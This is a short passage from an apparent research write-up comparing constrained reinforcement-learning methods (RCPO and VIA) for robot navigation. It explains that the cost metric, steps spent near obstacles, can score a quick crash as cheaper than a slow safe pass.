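In their results, the methods rank differently by collisions than by average cost. RCPO, which limits average cost, had the lowest average cost (1.17, compared with 1.52 for VIA) but more collisions than VIA (4.0% of episodes, compared with 1.7%), though both differences are small relative to the variation in the results. Cost in this task is the number of steps the robot spends too close to an obstacle, and a collision ends the episode. A quick crash can therefore have a lower cost than a slow, safe pass, so even a perfectly measured CVaR over whole episodes could miss the crash.
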